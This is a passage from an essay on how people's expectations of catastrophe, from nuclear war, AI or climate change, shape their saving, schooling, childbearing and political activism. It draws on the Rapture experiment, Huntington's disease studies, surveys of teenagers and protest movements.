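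The same difficulty affects ordinary financial decisions. The imaginary bus driver may have taken out her twenty-five-year mortgage because she expected a long life or because she doubted she would have one. She gets the house now, and the bank bears the risk that war will come before she finishes repaying the loan in 2008. An economist who found only the mortgage in her records couldn't tell which reason was hers.

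### The Rapture experiment

Researchers who want to infer people's beliefs from how they handle money have to separate belief from impatience. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues had an unusual chance to do this in May 2011, which they reported in *The Economics of Faith* (2012). Harold Camping, president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, had announced that the Rapture would take place on May 21. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on earth until its destruction in October. If he was right, nobody would have any use for money after May 21.

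The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study meetings in Alameda, California, on May 8 and 15. They asked his followers to choose between $5 that day and various larger sums in four weeks. For comparison, they went to a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe Christ will return soon, but hold that nobody can know the date. The results cover 23 followers of Family Radio and 29 Adventists.

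Each participant saw a picture of fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount that they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball at random. If the participant had circled that amount, the researchers wrote them a check for it that they could cash four weeks later. Otherwise, the participant got a $5 check that they could cash immediately. Because the ball set the size of the payment, participants couldn't gain by pretending to want more than they did. The smallest amount a participant circled was the least they would accept in four weeks instead of $5 now.

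The typical Adventist was willing to give up $5 now for $7 later. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 either required the largest sum offered or refused every sum, and the other required at least $200. They preferred $5 now to hundreds of dollars later because they expected the later money to be useless.

The researchers could use the two groups' answers to calculate the minimum strength of the followers' belief. The Adventists would take $7 in four weeks in place of $5 now, so, prophecy aside, they valued a dollar in four weeks at about 71 cents today. If the followers were equally impatient, those who preferred $5 now to $500 later must have put the chance of the world carrying on at no more than 5/(0.71 × 500), or about 1.4 percent. They were therefore at least 98.6 percent sure of the Rapture, which agrees with what most of them said on the questionnaire.

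The two groups may have differed in more than their belief in the date. Camping's followers may have trusted the researchers less, or felt that accepting money for June would be a small betrayal of God, in which case their choices may have reflected loyalty as much as belief. To test whether belief weakened when it cost more, the researchers gave some people a 6 percent chance that their choice would count and others a 50 percent chance. By their figures, someone willing to wait for any sum above $5 stood to gain $79 on average if the choice counted. A believer who refused any later payment therefore gave up an expected $4 or $5 in the first condition and about $37 in the second. The higher cost made no difference, but the sample was small and $37 is a small sum to give up for one's faith. The researchers wanted to try larger sums, but their ethics board refused.

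The press also reported that some followers had emptied their bank accounts or wound down their businesses, and several people in the experiment said they were making similar decisions. On May 22, the day after the predicted judgment, they still had bills to pay. On an online message board, believers proposed one new date after another, each usually within a day, until Camping announced on May 23 that the judgment had been a spiritual one.

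The experiment shows that people can sincerely believe the world is about to end and act on it with their own money, even when they know no one is watching. But we can learn little from it about people who are less certain, including most people who fear an AI catastrophe. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, the risk over any four weeks is about 0.5 percent. If she would otherwise wait four weeks for $7, she should now ask for about $7.04, and an experiment of this size could not detect that difference.

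A version for AI would need payments many years away. If the money came in ten years, the same woman should ask for twice as much as an equally patient person who expects no catastrophe. Researchers would have to find a payer that both people trusted to still be there in ten years, and ask each of them what they expected money to be worth in a world with very powerful AI.

### Pensions at RAND and in AI safety

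In 2025, The Atlantic reported that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not contributing to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason. He also expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people were still around.

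The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tells a similar story about the Cold War. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he writes that employees of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy, "famously" did not contribute to their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He gives no source. The nearest thing to a first-hand account comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. According to Bunk's profile *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*, Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that he and his colleagues thought they were "working to save the world", but that he was so doubtful they would succeed that he didn't pay into RAND's "extremely generous" pension plan.

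That supports the story for Ellsberg, who was then in his late twenties, but not for RAND's staff in general. He was also recalling the decision almost sixty years later. The world survived and he lived to be 92, so he would have had many years to collect the pension.

The AI examples have the same limits. Journalists are more likely to write about a researcher who doesn't save for retirement than one who puts away 10 percent of her salary every month, so we can't tell from their articles how common either is. People who are trying to prevent a catastrophe may also have a different reason to spend now. If they think the next five years will decide the outcome, a dollar spent on the problem today is worth far more to them than a dollar in 2055. They would then save less even if they spent nothing extra on themselves.

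Mowshowitz thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely, yet he advises people who agree with him to keep saving. An ordinary future might still happen, and people who haven't prepared for it will feel worse as it gets closer. Money would also be useful in some stranger futures, by letting its owner influence events. He adds that an American who changes her mind can empty a retirement account in about a week, for a 10 percent penalty plus the tax due, and that the account's tax advantages make up for the penalty after not very many years. He advises against taking on any debt except a mortgage, since the loan may come due while the borrower is still alive.

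This is mostly good advice for people with ordinary uncertainty about when catastrophe might come. Missing a few holidays because you saved too much is much better than being poor in old age because you saved nothing and the catastrophe never came. For the software engineer who gave a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in her lifetime, the yearly risk over forty years is about 1.3 percent. After allowing for that risk, a dollar invested for thirty years at 5 percent still has an expected value of almost $3. The advice is less convincing for someone who puts the chance at 90 percent within ten years. Even she should keep some savings, but she can reasonably spend much more than her neighbors.

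### What AI does to saving

The threat of nuclear war gave people only one strong reason to change how much they saved, which was that they might not live to use the money. AI gives people several reasons, and these conflict. A translator who expects to lose her job has a reason to save more now, which economists call precautionary saving. If she expects AI to make everyone rich, she has a reason to save less, because an extra dollar will mean more to her today than when she is rich. If she expects extinction, she should also save less. But if she expects machines to do most of the work and their owners to take most of the income, she should buy as many shares as she can while she still earns a salary.

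The only large survey to connect worry about AI with saving is about jobs. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026) examines employed respondents in two waves of a nationally representative online survey of about 1,300 American household heads, conducted in December 2024 and December 2025. In December 2025, about 10 percent of these workers were afraid of losing their own job to AI.

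These workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after adjustment for income, age, recent saving and other characteristics. The theory of precautionary saving predicts the opposite, that they would plan to save more. In 2025, 21 percent of all workers expected to save a smaller share, up from 11 percent in 2024.

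The researchers suspect that many worried workers were already short of money or soon expected to be. In the 2025 survey, being able to afford less than the year before made about twice as much difference to saving plans as worry about AI did, and workers with both problems were the most likely to expect to save less. A worker who thinks she will be laid off in March may expect to be living on her savings by summer. She would then expect to save less because of the job loss she fears, not because she has decided to enjoy life while she can.

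The survey recorded workers' plans rather than their bank balances, and it counted investing separately from saving. A worker who planned to put spare cash into AI companies instead of a savings account could therefore say that she expected to save less. The survey had no question about catastrophe, so it can't show whether any of these workers doubted that they would live to retire. It does show that people with the same worry can be in very different financial positions, so researchers studying the effect of expecting extinction will also have to measure fear of losing a job.

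Interest rates offer a way to study the question without asking anyone. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting either very fast growth or extinction would make people save less and borrow more. Borrowers would then compete for a smaller pool of savings, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. In the standard model, the real rate is roughly:

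ρ + γ*g* + *h*

Here *g* is the growth rate people expect, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer. With a discount rate of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and γ equal to 1, the real rate is 3 percent. If people expect growth of 10 percent a year instead, the real rate rises to 11 percent. If they expect 2 percent growth but see a 6.7 percent yearly risk of extinction, the real rate rises to almost 10 percent.

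The three economists found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, which supports half of the argument. They have no comparable evidence for extinction, because there has never been a modern bond market in which most investors expected it. In early 2023 they concluded that long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI of either kind within about thirty years. But AI has advanced so much since then that their conclusion is weak evidence of what investors expect now.

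A rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret. Slemrod suggested in 1986 that the nuclear threat might affect interest rates as well as saving. Real rates were very high in the early 1980s, when fear of war was at its peak, but mainly because the Federal Reserve had raised rates to bring down inflation. AI companies that borrow to build data centers also push rates up, regardless of beliefs about extinction. And since expecting great wealth and expecting death would both raise rates, a rise alone would not show which one investors expected.

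## Schooling, children and other long-term plans

People who give up on a degree or on having children because they expect a catastrophe may lose more, if it never comes, than they would by saving too little. A worker who stops paying into a pension can start again next year, but it is harder to go back and finish a degree at forty, and a couple who put off having children for too long may find that they can't have any.

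People may say that a threat affects their plans, intend to act differently because of it, or actually act differently. A sixteen-year-old in 1984 could truthfully tell a pollster that nuclear war influenced her plans, tell a friend that she would never have children because of it, and still have two children by 1996. Most of the nuclear evidence consists of survey answers about whether the threat influenced people's plans.

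### What young people said about their plans

Gallup's 1984 survey of American teenagers also asked whether the possibility of nuclear war influenced their plans for the future. Beardslee reports that 49 percent said it had some influence, and 25 percent called that influence serious. Two-thirds of the teenagers thought a nuclear war was at least somewhat likely, so at least one in six must have thought so but said it made no difference to their plans.

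Harvey, Howell and Colthorpe (1985), in *Canadian Adolescents' Concerns in the Nuclear Age*, asked 133 middle-class students on Vancouver Island a similar question. They took the question from an earlier survey of teenagers in the American South, so the two sets of answers can be compared.

| Does the possible destruction of civilization enter into your plans for the future? | Vancouver Island, 1984 | American South, 1983 |
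|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 12% | 19% |
| Moderately | 21% | 23% |
| Little | 36% | 33% |
| Not at all | 30% | 22% |

In both places, about four in five students saw at least a moderate probability that civilization would be destroyed in their lifetimes, yet more than half said this had little or no effect on their plans. More of the Americans reported a large effect, which may be because they had first read two paragraphs about growing concern over nuclear weapons.

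Some of the Canadian students sounded gloomier when Harvey and colleagues interviewed them. They talked at length about feeling helpless, and many were unsure how to plan for the future or why they should. The questionnaire is a better guide to how common such doubts were, because the researchers don't explain how they chose whom to interview, and a long conversation about nuclear war would make most people doubt their plans for a while.

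The bleakest results came from Scandinavia. For *Scandinavian Youth View the Future*, Raundalen and Finnoy (1986) collected essays about the future from roughly 3,000 Norwegians and 1,000 Swedes aged 12 to 19. They classed 44 percent of the first 1,800 essays as pessimistic, meaning profoundly hopeless about peace and life on earth, including the writer's own survival. This category describes the students' outlook, and those who felt hopeless may still have been studying for exams.

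More than 20 percent, however, wrote that long-term education or training was meaningless because the world's future was so uncertain. It is unclear whether this percentage is of all the students or only of those who wrote about long-term plans. A few students added that there was no point in avoiding alcohol or drugs if the world might soon be destroyed.

The students had ranked ten world problems on the same form, so they were already thinking about disasters. Raundalen and Finnoy accept that a different format might have produced different answers. They also could not choose schools entirely at random, because some school authorities objected to the subject so strongly that they refused the survey.

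The answers also changed with age. Nuclear weapons were the top problem for 65 percent of 12-year-olds but only 39 percent of 19-year-olds, while the share who put unemployment first rose from 6 to 28 percent. Pessimism tended to fall with age too. The students closest to choosing courses and jobs were therefore less preoccupied with the bomb than the younger ones.

Evidence about specific intentions is thinner. A few of the 31 Boston teenagers whom Goodman's team interviewed had decided not to have children, and some planned to move away from cities. The teenagers also said that the threat made them live more in the present, much as 24 percent of the Toronto students admitted at least some desire to live only for today. But a sixteen-year-old gives up nothing by deciding against having children, and has many years to reconsider. The sample is also too small to estimate how many other teenagers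 felt the same way.

### What people did

When Beardslee reviewed the research in 1986, nobody had studied whether worried teenagers went on to leave school earlier, marry later or have fewer children.

Fallout shelters were the most visible test of whether adults would act on their expectation of war. When President Kennedy encouraged Americans to prepare for fallout in 1961, about half of them expected a world war within five years, but at most a few percent of households built a shelter.

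People who didn't build shelters may still have believed a war was coming. Shelters were expensive, and people who rented a flat had nowhere to put one. Someone who thought that nobody would survive a nuclear war, or who didn't want to live in what was left, had no reason to build one. Families that built shelters were planning for life after the war, so shelter building is partly a measure of hope that such a life was possible.

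Births don't follow the fear of war in any obvious way either. In 1954, in the middle of the baby boom, the average American thought another world war was as likely as not. In the later 1960s Americans worried much less about nuclear war and had fewer children. If fear discouraged people from having children, its effect was much smaller than those of prosperity, earlier marriage and, later, the contraceptive pill. National totals can't show whether fear led the most frightened couples to have fewer children.

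### When people's own lives are shorter

Better evidence about cause and effect comes from people whose life expectancy changed for reasons unrelated to their outlook, such as people at risk of Huntington's disease. This inherited brain disorder usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about twenty years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it will develop the disease if they live long enough.

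*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compares people who had the same initial risk of Huntington's disease, some of whom turned out to carry the mutation that causes it. Because inheritance is a matter of chance, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The researchers estimate that a 10 percent shorter life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 10 percent. Huntington's also impairs thinking, which could have held back some students directly, although most people show no symptoms until well after college age.

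In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney studied Sri Lanka from 1946 to 1953, when better access to hospitals, midwives, ambulances and new drugs cut deaths in childbirth by 70 percent. Before then, women had five children on average and about a 9 percent lifetime risk of dying in childbirth. The drop in deaths added 1.5 years to a fifteen-year-old girl's expected life before age 65, an increase of about 4 percent.

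If people study more when they expect to live longer, girls should have gained more schooling than boys, particularly in the districts where childbirth had become much safer. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found this pattern across the country's nineteen districts. Girls' literacy rose by about one percentage point relative to boys', and their schooling by 0.17 years, or 4 percent. Fewer girls also lost their mothers, but that could explain less than half of the rise in literacy, even if every motherless girl had grown up unable to read.

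The literacy result is more dependable than the schooling result, because many women's years of schooling were missing from the census, and they were not missing at random. A simple comparison showed no effect on years of schooling. The 0.17-year effect appeared only after the researchers corrected statistically for the missing answers.

We can use the Sri Lankan figures to make a rough prediction about nuclear war. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney calculate that the fall in deaths was equivalent to lowering people's discount rate by 0.17 percentage points, so schooling changed by about one year for each percentage point. As with saving, a one-in-three lifetime chance of nuclear war has about the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate, so a student who fully accounted for that risk might get about a year less schooling.

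The result comes from Sri Lankan women who had about four years of schooling, so applying it to American high school seniors is a large extrapolation. If it did hold for the roughly one-third of seniors who expected annihilation in 1982, average schooling would have fallen by about four months, and a change in the wages of college graduates could easily have hidden that drop.

### Why people who are unsure plan as if they were safe

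The prediction also assumes that people adjust their plans in proportion to how likely they think a disaster is. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011), an earlier paper on Huntington's, gives reason to doubt this. It uses data on 1,001 Americans and Canadians at risk of the disease, who were followed for up to ten years. None had taken the genetic test when they joined the study, and fewer than 10 percent took it during the study, although the test is completely accurate.

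People who were certain they carried the mutation were more likely to make major changes to their finances and leisure than people who were certain they did not, and somewhat more likely to retire. People who were unsure behaved almost exactly like those who were certain they did not carry it. For marriage, retirement and finances, this was true even when their symptoms made the disease nearly certain.

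Many of these people also greatly underestimated their risk. Examiners were more than 99 percent sure that some of the untested people had the disease. On average, those people put their chance of carrying the mutation at 52 percent, and 11 percent of them said they had no chance of carrying it. This is better evidence of denial than anything in the nuclear surveys, because the researchers could compare each person's estimate with a medical probability. However, the examiners did not tell people their conclusions, so some may simply not have recognized the signs.

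Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a healthy future. Suppose being healthy is worth 1 to a woman at risk, and making the wrong plans costs her Φ, whether she wrongly plans for health or for illness. Let δ be the weight she gives to the pleasure of anticipation. Until she takes the test, she can believe whatever she finds comforting, but she has to plan accordingly. In the model, she plans as if she were healthy until her true risk passes:

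1/2 + δ(1 + Φ)/(4Φ)

If she gets no pleasure from anticipation, δ is zero and she changes her plans once her risk passes 50 percent. With δ at 0.8 and Φ at 0.9, she doesn't change them until it passes 92 percent, because below that level the comfort of expecting to be well outweighs the likely harm from having the wrong plans.

The model helps explain how someone can think catastrophe is likely and still live normally. Many long-term plans are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to have a child. If both mistakes are equally bad, a person who sees a 40 percent chance of catastrophe should plan for the world to survive, and she can do so without being in denial. Normal plans are more surprising in someone who puts the chance at 80 percent. If she is like the people at risk of Huntington's, her plans may not change until she feels almost certain.

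### A danger to one person and a danger to everyone

Surprisingly, among people who had been unmarried, those certain they carried the Huntington's mutation were about 17 percentage points more likely to have married in the past year than those certain they did not. Among people under 40, they were also about 22 points more likely to report a pregnancy (their own or a partner's). Oster and colleagues suggest that people with less time to live may marry and have children sooner, but caution that the estimates come from a small group.

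The Boston teenagers who had decided against children drew the opposite conclusion from a short future. The difference is probably that a woman with Huntington's expects the world to continue after she dies. Her children may inherit the disease, but they may also live to old age. A nuclear war or an AI catastrophe could kill her children along with her, so having them sooner would not give them a longer life.

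Births in Sri Lanka fit this explanation. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney point out that safer childbirth gives couples a reason to have more children both because the mother is less likely to die and because a daughter can expect to live longer. The birth rate seems to have risen by about 4 percent in response, though they call this estimate tentative. A danger that shortens children's lives should therefore make people less willing to have them, but the Sri Lankan figures can't show by how much, because the risk to mothers fell at the same time.

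The size of the risk matters a great deal for long-term plans. A baby born today has an 83 percent chance of reaching eighteen without a catastrophe if the yearly risk is 1 percent, but only a 29 percent chance if it is 6.7 percent, which amounts to 50 percent over ten years.

It is also harder to believe that a shared danger will affect one's own life. Someone who tests positive for Huntington's knows that her prospects differ from her friends', and her doctor will agree. Someone who expects a nuclear war has no such test, and she sees her friends applying to medical school and buying cots. Their behavior is weak evidence that she is wrong, and she will fall behind them if she stops studying and the war never comes. I therefore expect a shared danger to change schooling less than a personal one of the same size.

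### Climate worry and hesitation about children

Climate change is a more recent example of a shared danger. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Asked whether climate change made them think "I am hesitant to have children", 39 percent said yes. The share ranged from 23 percent in Nigeria to 48 percent in Brazil, and was 36 percent in the United States.

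Invitations to the survey did not reveal its subject, so it should not have attracted mainly people worried about the climate. But respondents could answer only yes, no or prefer not to say, and Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can exaggerate agreement. A yes could mean anything from a passing doubt about having children to a firm decision against it.

On the same list, 56 percent said that climate change made them think "humanity is doomed". So at least 16 percent of the sample agreed with this without saying that they were hesitant to have children. Perhaps they hadn't thought about what one answer implied for the other. They may also have used "doomed" to mean something bad and distant that their own children might never see.

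People who hesitate to have children may still have them, and people decide against children for many other reasons, including housing costs and not finding a partner. To learn whether climate worry reduces births, researchers would have to record people's worry and their wish for children at twenty, then count their children at forty. They would also have to compare worried people with unworried people who had wanted children equally. A falling national birth rate isn't enough evidence, because births can fall for any of these reasons.

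### Plans made in the expectation of AI

Some people have already changed their long-term plans because of AI. One participant in an online discussion said that over a few months they had come to expect very powerful AI about twenty years sooner than before. They moved their career toward AI, gave more parties for people they loved, and spent more freely, though they kept saving for retirement. Another participant felt torn about having children. These people chose to discuss the subject, so their accounts don't show how common such changes are.

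Most of these changes would be easy to undo. A person who moves into AI safety and finds the danger exaggerated can look for another job, and few people would regret time spent on parties. Decisions about having children are harder to reverse.

People can also change their plans, like their savings, because they fear for their jobs rather than their lives. Suppose two students leave a computer science course. One expects AI to write all the software by the time she graduates, so she trains as a nurse. The other thinks everyone may be dead within ten years, so she sees little point in any degree. Both would appear in enrollment figures as students who left because of AI, but only the second has shortened her time horizon, because the first still expects a long working life and is training for it.

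The nuclear surveys had a similar problem, because a student who said that he couldn't see the point of planning might have been thinking about nuclear war or about the lack of jobs. Harvey and colleagues put structural unemployment in British Columbia at about 25 percent around the time of their survey, and they mention evidence that teenagers there were unsure about their careers.

Suppose a 32-year-old woman wants a child but thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. She is thinking of waiting until she is 42, when she expects to know whether the danger has passed.

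If the catastrophe comes in 2033, waiting will have spared her from seeing it reach a six-year-old child of her own, but she will also have missed six years as a parent. Reasonable people disagree about whether a short and possibly happy life would have been worth having for the child.

A woman of 32 might put off having a child because she expects a catastrophe. If it never comes, she will be relieved, but at 42 she may no longer be able to conceive. If she had gone ahead, she would by then have a child of about nine.

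Waiting two years is less of a gamble, since she can probably still have a child at 34. But waiting helps only if she will know more by then. If she thinks the risk will stay at 6.7 percent a year, the next ten years will look just as dangerous at 34 as they did at 32, and she will have the same reason to wait. If she expects the next two years to show whether AI can be made safe, a short wait makes more sense.

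Waiting may leave her permanently without children, but having a child can't be undone either, so that risk alone doesn't mean she should go ahead. She needs to decide in advance what news would change her mind and how long she will wait for it. Otherwise she could put off the decision two years at a time and reach 42 without ever having chosen not to have children.

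## When fear leads to political action

People who expect a catastrophe can rearrange their own lives around it or try to prevent it. Most Americans in the early 1980s supported a freeze on nuclear arms, but Fiske found that most never wrote to a politician, gave money to a campaign or signed a petition. Most people do little about most political issues, so this inaction is easier to explain than why a small minority did more.

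### Activists and survivalists

Fiske draws on a study by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw of people who campaigned against nuclear weapons and of survivalists, who prepared to live through a war. Both groups tended to think a nuclear war relatively likely, but they had opposite beliefs about what anyone could do.

| | Can people prevent a nuclear war? | Can people survive one? | Worry | Typical actions |
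|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | Little sign that they thought their own actions mattered | No | Seldom | None |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes, if citizens work together | No | Sometimes more than other people | Letters, donations |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Little | Shelters, stores of food, evacuation plans |

So someone who expects a war may lobby Congress or dig a shelter, depending on which she thinks would help.

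Survivalists don't fit well with the idea that people act when they feel in control. They thought historical forces would decide whether a war came, and they felt they had little control over their lives in general. Yet they put a lot of effort into preparing. Perhaps people can act without a general sense of control, as long as they believe in one particular remedy.

Most of the activists were not full-time campaigners. Some had only written a few letters and given some money, which was still far more than the average person did. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in detail, with people screaming and buildings on fire. Their friends and families supported what they did, and they tended to be active on other political issues too, so it is hard to say how much of their activism came from their beliefs about nuclear war and how much from their friends and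 families.

### Why a bigger danger may not be a better reason to act

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesnt Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear-War*, attribute the general inaction to a sense that one person can't make a difference. A schoolteacher who puts the chance of nuclear war at 33 percent, and thinks it will stay there even if she spends every Saturday collecting signatures, sees nothing to gain by campaigning. If a documentary then convinces her that the chance is 60 percent, with or without her signatures, she is more frightened but has no more reason to act.

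If *p* is the risk when she does nothing, *e* is the share of that risk her action would remove, and *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be, the benefit of acting is:

*p* × *e* × *L*

When *e* is zero, the benefit is zero however high the risk. But if she thinks a campaign could remove a tenth of the risk, it would lower a 33 percent risk by 3.3 percentage points and a 60 percent risk by 6 points, so the documentary would nearly double her reason to join. Fear and political efficacy multiply each other, so neither is enough alone. This fits Fiske's evidence that people who thought nuclear war both likely and terrible were more inclined to get involved, as were people who felt politically capable and believed that political action works.

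Fuld and Nevin add that people who think acting makes no difference may also fail to recognize real threats. A driver learns which noises from her car are serious because she can take it to a garage. Someone who would do the same thing however great the danger of war has little reason to find out how great it is.

The argument is weaker if people care about others. Suppose one more campaigner lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten million (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). This reduces the schoolteacher's own risk of dying by about as much as driving eight fewer miles, and the drive to the rally might be longer than that. But if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, she saves 800 lives on average. Even a tiny effect could therefore be a good reason to act, so people who do nothing must think their effect is zero, ignore very small chances, or give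 little weight to strangers.

### Experiments with fear

If fear leads to action only when paired with a remedy, frightening people should have mixed results, as it did in the one experiment with a clear result. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, compared messages meant to frighten people, to strengthen their belief that they could make a difference, or to inform them. Fear made women more active on nuclear arms and men less active.

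Campaigners who looked only at the average could have missed this difference, because a frightening message that brings in ten women and drives away ten men seems to have no effect. The men may have dealt with the fear by playing down the danger, which would fit the three-country survey of students in which men reported more denial than women. But differences between the sexes in a single experiment are often due to chance, so this one is only a reason for campaigners to test frightening messages before relying on them.

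The thesis also found that denial and a sense of power over political events directly affected people's intentions to act. This result comes from a statistical model of how people's attitudes related to their intentions, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of messages.

A frightened person can try to reduce the danger or the fear. If she sees no way to reduce the danger, she can still turn off the news, decide that the experts are exaggerating, or think about something else. Fuld and Nevin therefore concluded that teaching people about the nuclear threat would probably not work unless it also made them feel they could do something about it.

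### *The Day After*

The broadcast of *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath, on American television in November 1983 was a national test of this. Fiske found scores of studies of the film. Even people who hadn't watched it thought about nuclear war more in the weeks that followed, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film.

People also became more pessimistic about whether there would be enough shelters, food and medical care after a war, and whether anyone could rebuild the country. In one study, both viewers and nonviewers felt more hopeless afterwards. But study after study found no change in people's views on arms control or defense spending, or in their belief that they could influence decisions about war and peace. The White House, Congress and the newspapers did not receive a flood of letters and calls either.

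Some people responded by calling a toll-free number given on television and contacting antinuclear groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information rather than to offer help.

The film didn't cover policy or what citizens could achieve, so it raised fear without changing viewers' sense of political efficacy. Most Americans also already supported a nuclear freeze, which left little room for support to grow. The Connecticut thesis found no effects of watching the film either, but people who felt more control over politics were more likely to watch it. A study that compared viewers with nonviewers only afterwards could therefore have mistaken this existing difference for an effect of the film.

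*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to interest the public in AI risk, describes *The Day After* as a success that changed both public opinion and policy. The studies in Fiske's review are evidence that the film increased attention, but not that it changed opinion. It may still have affected policy through President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had depressed him.

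### Do people act because they feel effective?

Antinuclear activists had a strong sense of political efficacy, but they may have gained it through activism. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) writes that when he began organizing full-time for PauseAI, a group that wants to pause development of the most advanced AI, its largest British protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. A year later, 63 British politicians had signed its open letter. A volunteer who helped collect those signatures has good reason to feel more effective than when she joined. If researchers surveyed her only afterward, they could easily conclude that her confidence had led her to volunteer.

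Many people also protest without expecting much from it. The University of Exeter's *“Significant work” needed to involve Black and Asian communities in environmental demonstrations* describes a survey of people at The Big One, a climate demonstration by Extinction Rebellion. Nearly two-thirds thought the protest was at best slightly effective at persuading the government to take climate change seriously. Yet 92 percent said they were likely to support the group's mass demonstrations in future, so more than half of those surveyed must have held both views.

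Some committed activists did not think that the government would listen. They may have hoped to influence other people, felt that they ought to be there, or enjoyed the company. Fuld and Nevin's argument applies better to people deciding whether to take part for the first time than to people who already have friends in the movement.

People can also believe that a danger can be reduced without believing that people like them can reduce it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 92 percent of participants said that humanity could do something to lower the risk of extinction at least slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the ability of governments to reduce it at 5.8, companies at 4.9 and social movements at 4.0. People with these views have a good reason to want the government to act but less reason to join a march, much like the Americans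 who supported a freeze and did nothing about it.

### How the antinuclear movement faded and returned

The history of the movement is another test of whether fear moves people to protest. The 1950s campaign against nuclear testing addressed a danger that people could picture and offered a remedy that governments could adopt. Boyer describes radioactive rain falling on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90, a product of the tests, turning up in milk and wheat in 1959. The campaign group SANE, founded in 1957, ran an advertisement showing the pediatrician Benjamin Spock gazing anxiously at a little girl. In May 1960 SANE filled Madison Square Garden, and 5,000 of those attending marched to the United Nations afterwards. By then, 77 percent of Americans wanted to extend the temporary halt to testing, the same share that later supported a freeze.

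Public opposition to nuclear testing fell when relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and rose when they improved. If fear of war were the main reason people opposed the tests, we would expect the reverse. When tension was high, many people probably wanted their own side to have the best weapons, and an agreement with Moscow must have seemed out of reach. A treaty looked possible, and therefore worth campaigning for, once relations improved.

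The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which had been the campaign's most concrete grievance. The arms race continued underground and in laboratories, but people were no longer finding its fallout in milk. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded.

Several of the causes Boyer gives for the decline, such as apparent progress in arms control and the loss of visible reminders, made people less afraid, but another made them feel less able to take part. During the 1960s, a small circle of specialists took over nuclear strategy. They used game theory and computer simulations and could always appeal to secret data. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought that ordinary citizens, and even Congress, could no longer judge such questions competently.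 In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, the provost of MIT, was surprised by how little the public cared either way about a proposed missile defense system.

By the early 1980s much of this had reversed. The accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979 had damaged faith in nuclear power, and the next arms control treaty had stalled after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The freeze campaign, launched in 1980, also made a simple demand, that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support it without understanding game theory. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York.

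Worry among high school seniors had started rising before the freeze campaign, which suggests that people were already afraid and that a mass movement formed once they had a clear demand to rally around. But the news was also getting worse in those years, and we can't tell from one country's history whether the demand or the news mattered more.

### How people think the world will end

People who expect the world to end imagine it in different ways. In *End of world beliefs are common*, published in 2026, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues separately measured five beliefs about the end: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control people feel they have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

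*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults from six religious groups, including people with no religion. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetimes. Each person then read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI, and said how serious it was and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem.

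UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end of the world was near saw these risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. Support for such action was lower among people who thought a divine force would bring about the end. People who felt some personal control over the end were also more willing to accept drastic government measures.

Most of this follows from the idea that people weigh what an action can change. People can presumably stop a danger they are causing, but if God has fixed the date of the end, a policy such as a carbon tax can't change it, and trying to may even seem impious. UC Irvine reports that people who blamed humans and thought the end was near supported more extreme action, whereas Petrova links blaming humans only to seeing greater risk. The evidence that blaming humans makes people want action is therefore less clear than the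 evidence about believing the end is near.

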